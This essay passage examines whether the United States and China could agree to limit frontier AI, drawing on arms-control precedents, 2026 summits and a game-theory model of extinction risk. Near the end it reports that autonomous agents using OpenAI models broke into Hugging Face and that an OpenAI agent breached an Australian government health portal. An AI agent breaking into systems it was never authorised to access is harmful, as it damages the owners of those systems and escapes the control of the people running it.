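Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager doubt that the leaders would agree to stop at all. They argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that there is no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They see the strongest precedent for non-proliferation combined with rules on use, in which the powers that have a weapon keep it and stop others from getting it.

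Biological weapons look like a counterexample, because President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969 and the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned such weapons completely. But the United States had nuclear weapons, which deterred a major attack more reliably. Germs were more useful to poorer countries, so Washington gave up little by accepting a ban. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and joined the ban, then secretly expanded its biological programme until the country's last years. Having nuclear weapons as a substitute made the treaty easier to sign, but without inspections that was not enough to make Moscow comply.

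Missile defence is a harder test. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit defences against long-range missiles to two sites each, and two years later to one. These defences had no substitute in the narrow sense that nothing else could shoot down a warhead on its way to a city. But both countries already protected themselves by threatening to retaliate, and a defence that seemed to work might have tempted its owner to strike first, so each valued the other's restraint.

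Both countries also gave up little by accepting the limits, because the technology was poor and an attacker could overwhelm it with more warheads. The United States closed its only permitted site in 1976, within months of completing it. By the time it left the treaty in 2002, it was more hopeful about the technology and wanted protection against smaller enemies. The case supports the general claim, but it also suggests that two rivals can restrain a technology for thirty years if they think it would make both less safe.

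The claim may be impossible to disprove, because when a country has given up a weapon, one can nearly always point to something else that did part of the same job. A more useful claim is that leaders find it easier to accept a limit when they can still defend their country without the weapon.

Frontier AI has partial substitutes. The draft treaty would let members keep existing models and build specialised ones, which would cover many economic uses. A nuclear arsenal would still deter invasion unless a rival's AI could find hidden submarines or disable missile command systems. A government that expected AI to do this would have no substitute for frontier AI, and would want very strong assurance that its rival had stopped developing it.

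Inspections to provide that assurance would be difficult. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* notes that inspectors can count explosives without weakening them, but cyber weapons lose most of their value once an opponent has seen them. It adds that great powers have not accepted anything as invasive as the inspections smaller states accept at their nuclear plants. That is slightly overstated, because the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors watch the gates of missile factories under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But those inspectors could count missiles without learning how they worked.

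### How American leaders describe the stake

American leaders often talk about AI as a contest with a single winner. Trump said in December 2025 that there could be only one and that it would probably be the United States or China. At the same event, Bessent said that the Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would be pointless if Chinese AI could get past it, according to Report's *ABŞ maliyyə naziri* (2025). In November 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred abbreviation for "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, Epoch Times).

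The administration's actions suggest that it sees a smaller stake than this claim implies. Taken literally, the claim would make any penalty worth bearing. A government that believed the winner would take everything is unlikely to have approved the sale of 879,000 advanced chips to its only serious competitor. According to KJZZ, Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but that China would then make its own. His commerce secretary has favoured selling chips and his treasury secretary has been more cautious, so the official view of the stake partly depends on who is advising him.

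Money is a large part of Washington's reluctance. Frudd reports that Trump told Fox News after the Shenzhen summit that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not "if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A treaty that stopped training would threaten the share prices of the companies building the data centres, and Scher and colleagues list costs to industry and financial markets among its disadvantages. Promising Washington continued chip supplies would not offset those losses.

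The Pentagon describes a more limited aim. Elbridge Colby, its top policy official, said on 1 December that the United States insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia but was not seeking the "strangulation" of China, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He also said Washington was open to "a deal of some kind". A country that wants a favourable balance might accept a freeze that preserved its lead, but that would give its rival more reason to refuse.

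### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular AI talks. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead these talks, and their teams had already held a first session on AI's risks and benefits, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at between one and two years, whereas independent estimates put it at seven or eight months. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. Some of the game-theory models predict this attitude from a front-runner that is confident of winning.

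Washington's main domestic step that month was a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). No law enforces it, so China could not rely on it as evidence of American restraint.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres. On the same day a Chinese spokeswoman criticised "closed and exclusive" groups when asked about the new American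 agreement on AI supply chains, as 曾 (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, and not to let it carry out major military actions on its own. He said this had "nothing to do with competition", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

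The agreement is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the written statements from the talks did not mention it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. The agreement would not limit the training of any model, and it probably requires little of either side for now, since few generals want a machine to start a war without their approval.

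Trump also announced that he and Xi would develop "joint guardrails" for AI, but did not say what these guardrails would be. The two governments scheduled the next session of their AI talks for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and the presidents planned a fourth meeting in Miami in December.

Chris McGuire, a former official on the National Security Council, thought that September's modest results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. His explanation fits the finding that near-equal rivals are the least likely to reach a deal. Even the incident channel would require both countries to first adopt domestic rules making AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which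 ones to pass on, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy who also spoke to VOA.

### Whether shared danger could bring the leaders in

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to join their treaty voluntarily once both countries' leaders understand that superintelligence could kill everyone, including the side that builds it. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% risk should be enough to motivate a halt.

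In Aarne and Petrie's model, a 10% risk of extinction does not persuade a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race to join the agreement. But the model treats extinction as no worse than losing the race. Suppose life under the agreement is worth 1, defeat is worth 0, and extinction is worth −x. Racing is then worth 1.08 − 0.1x to this leader, so it joins if x is above 0.8. This means it joins if it thinks going from defeat to extinction is more than 80% as bad as going from the agreement to defeat, which most people would accept.

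A leader who thinks winning is worth ten times as much as the agreement is harder to persuade. Racing is worth 7.2 − 0.1x, so x would have to be above 62 for that leader to prefer the agreement. The argument from danger therefore depends on how much leaders value winning as well as how much they fear the technology.

The events of 2026 give it some support. In July, autonomous agents using OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Washington and Beijing then agreed to the incident channel. Trump, who had refused any brakes in September, was promising guardrails by November and said the problem with superintelligence was that "it may be too super". Nobody had threatened to withhold anything from the United States to bring this about. But his party had just lost ground in the midterm elections,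 and he was facing criticism over technology outages at home, so fear of superintelligence may not have been his main reason.

Fear of what China will do with AI can also push a government to race. Bessent told CNBC that the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead, in the same interview in which he announced the agreement on military AI. Fear that nobody will control AI is instead a reason to stop, and warnings of this kind are becoming more common in the industry. VOA reports that on 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are.

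The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is an encouraging precedent. It frightened both superpowers, and within a year they had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Neither had to threaten the other's supplies. But they could still test underground, and they did not limit their missiles until 1972. Scher and colleagues similarly propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then tightening the rules in stages.

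The two governments may not have ten years. Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread, governments may build secret data centres, and better algorithms will make small clusters more dangerous, all of which would make a halt harder to verify. A disaster bad enough to persuade both to stop might come only after they had lost the ability to check each other's promises. Agreeing now on how to count chips and inspect data centres would require them to give up much less than stopping would, and would let them act faster if they became frightened.
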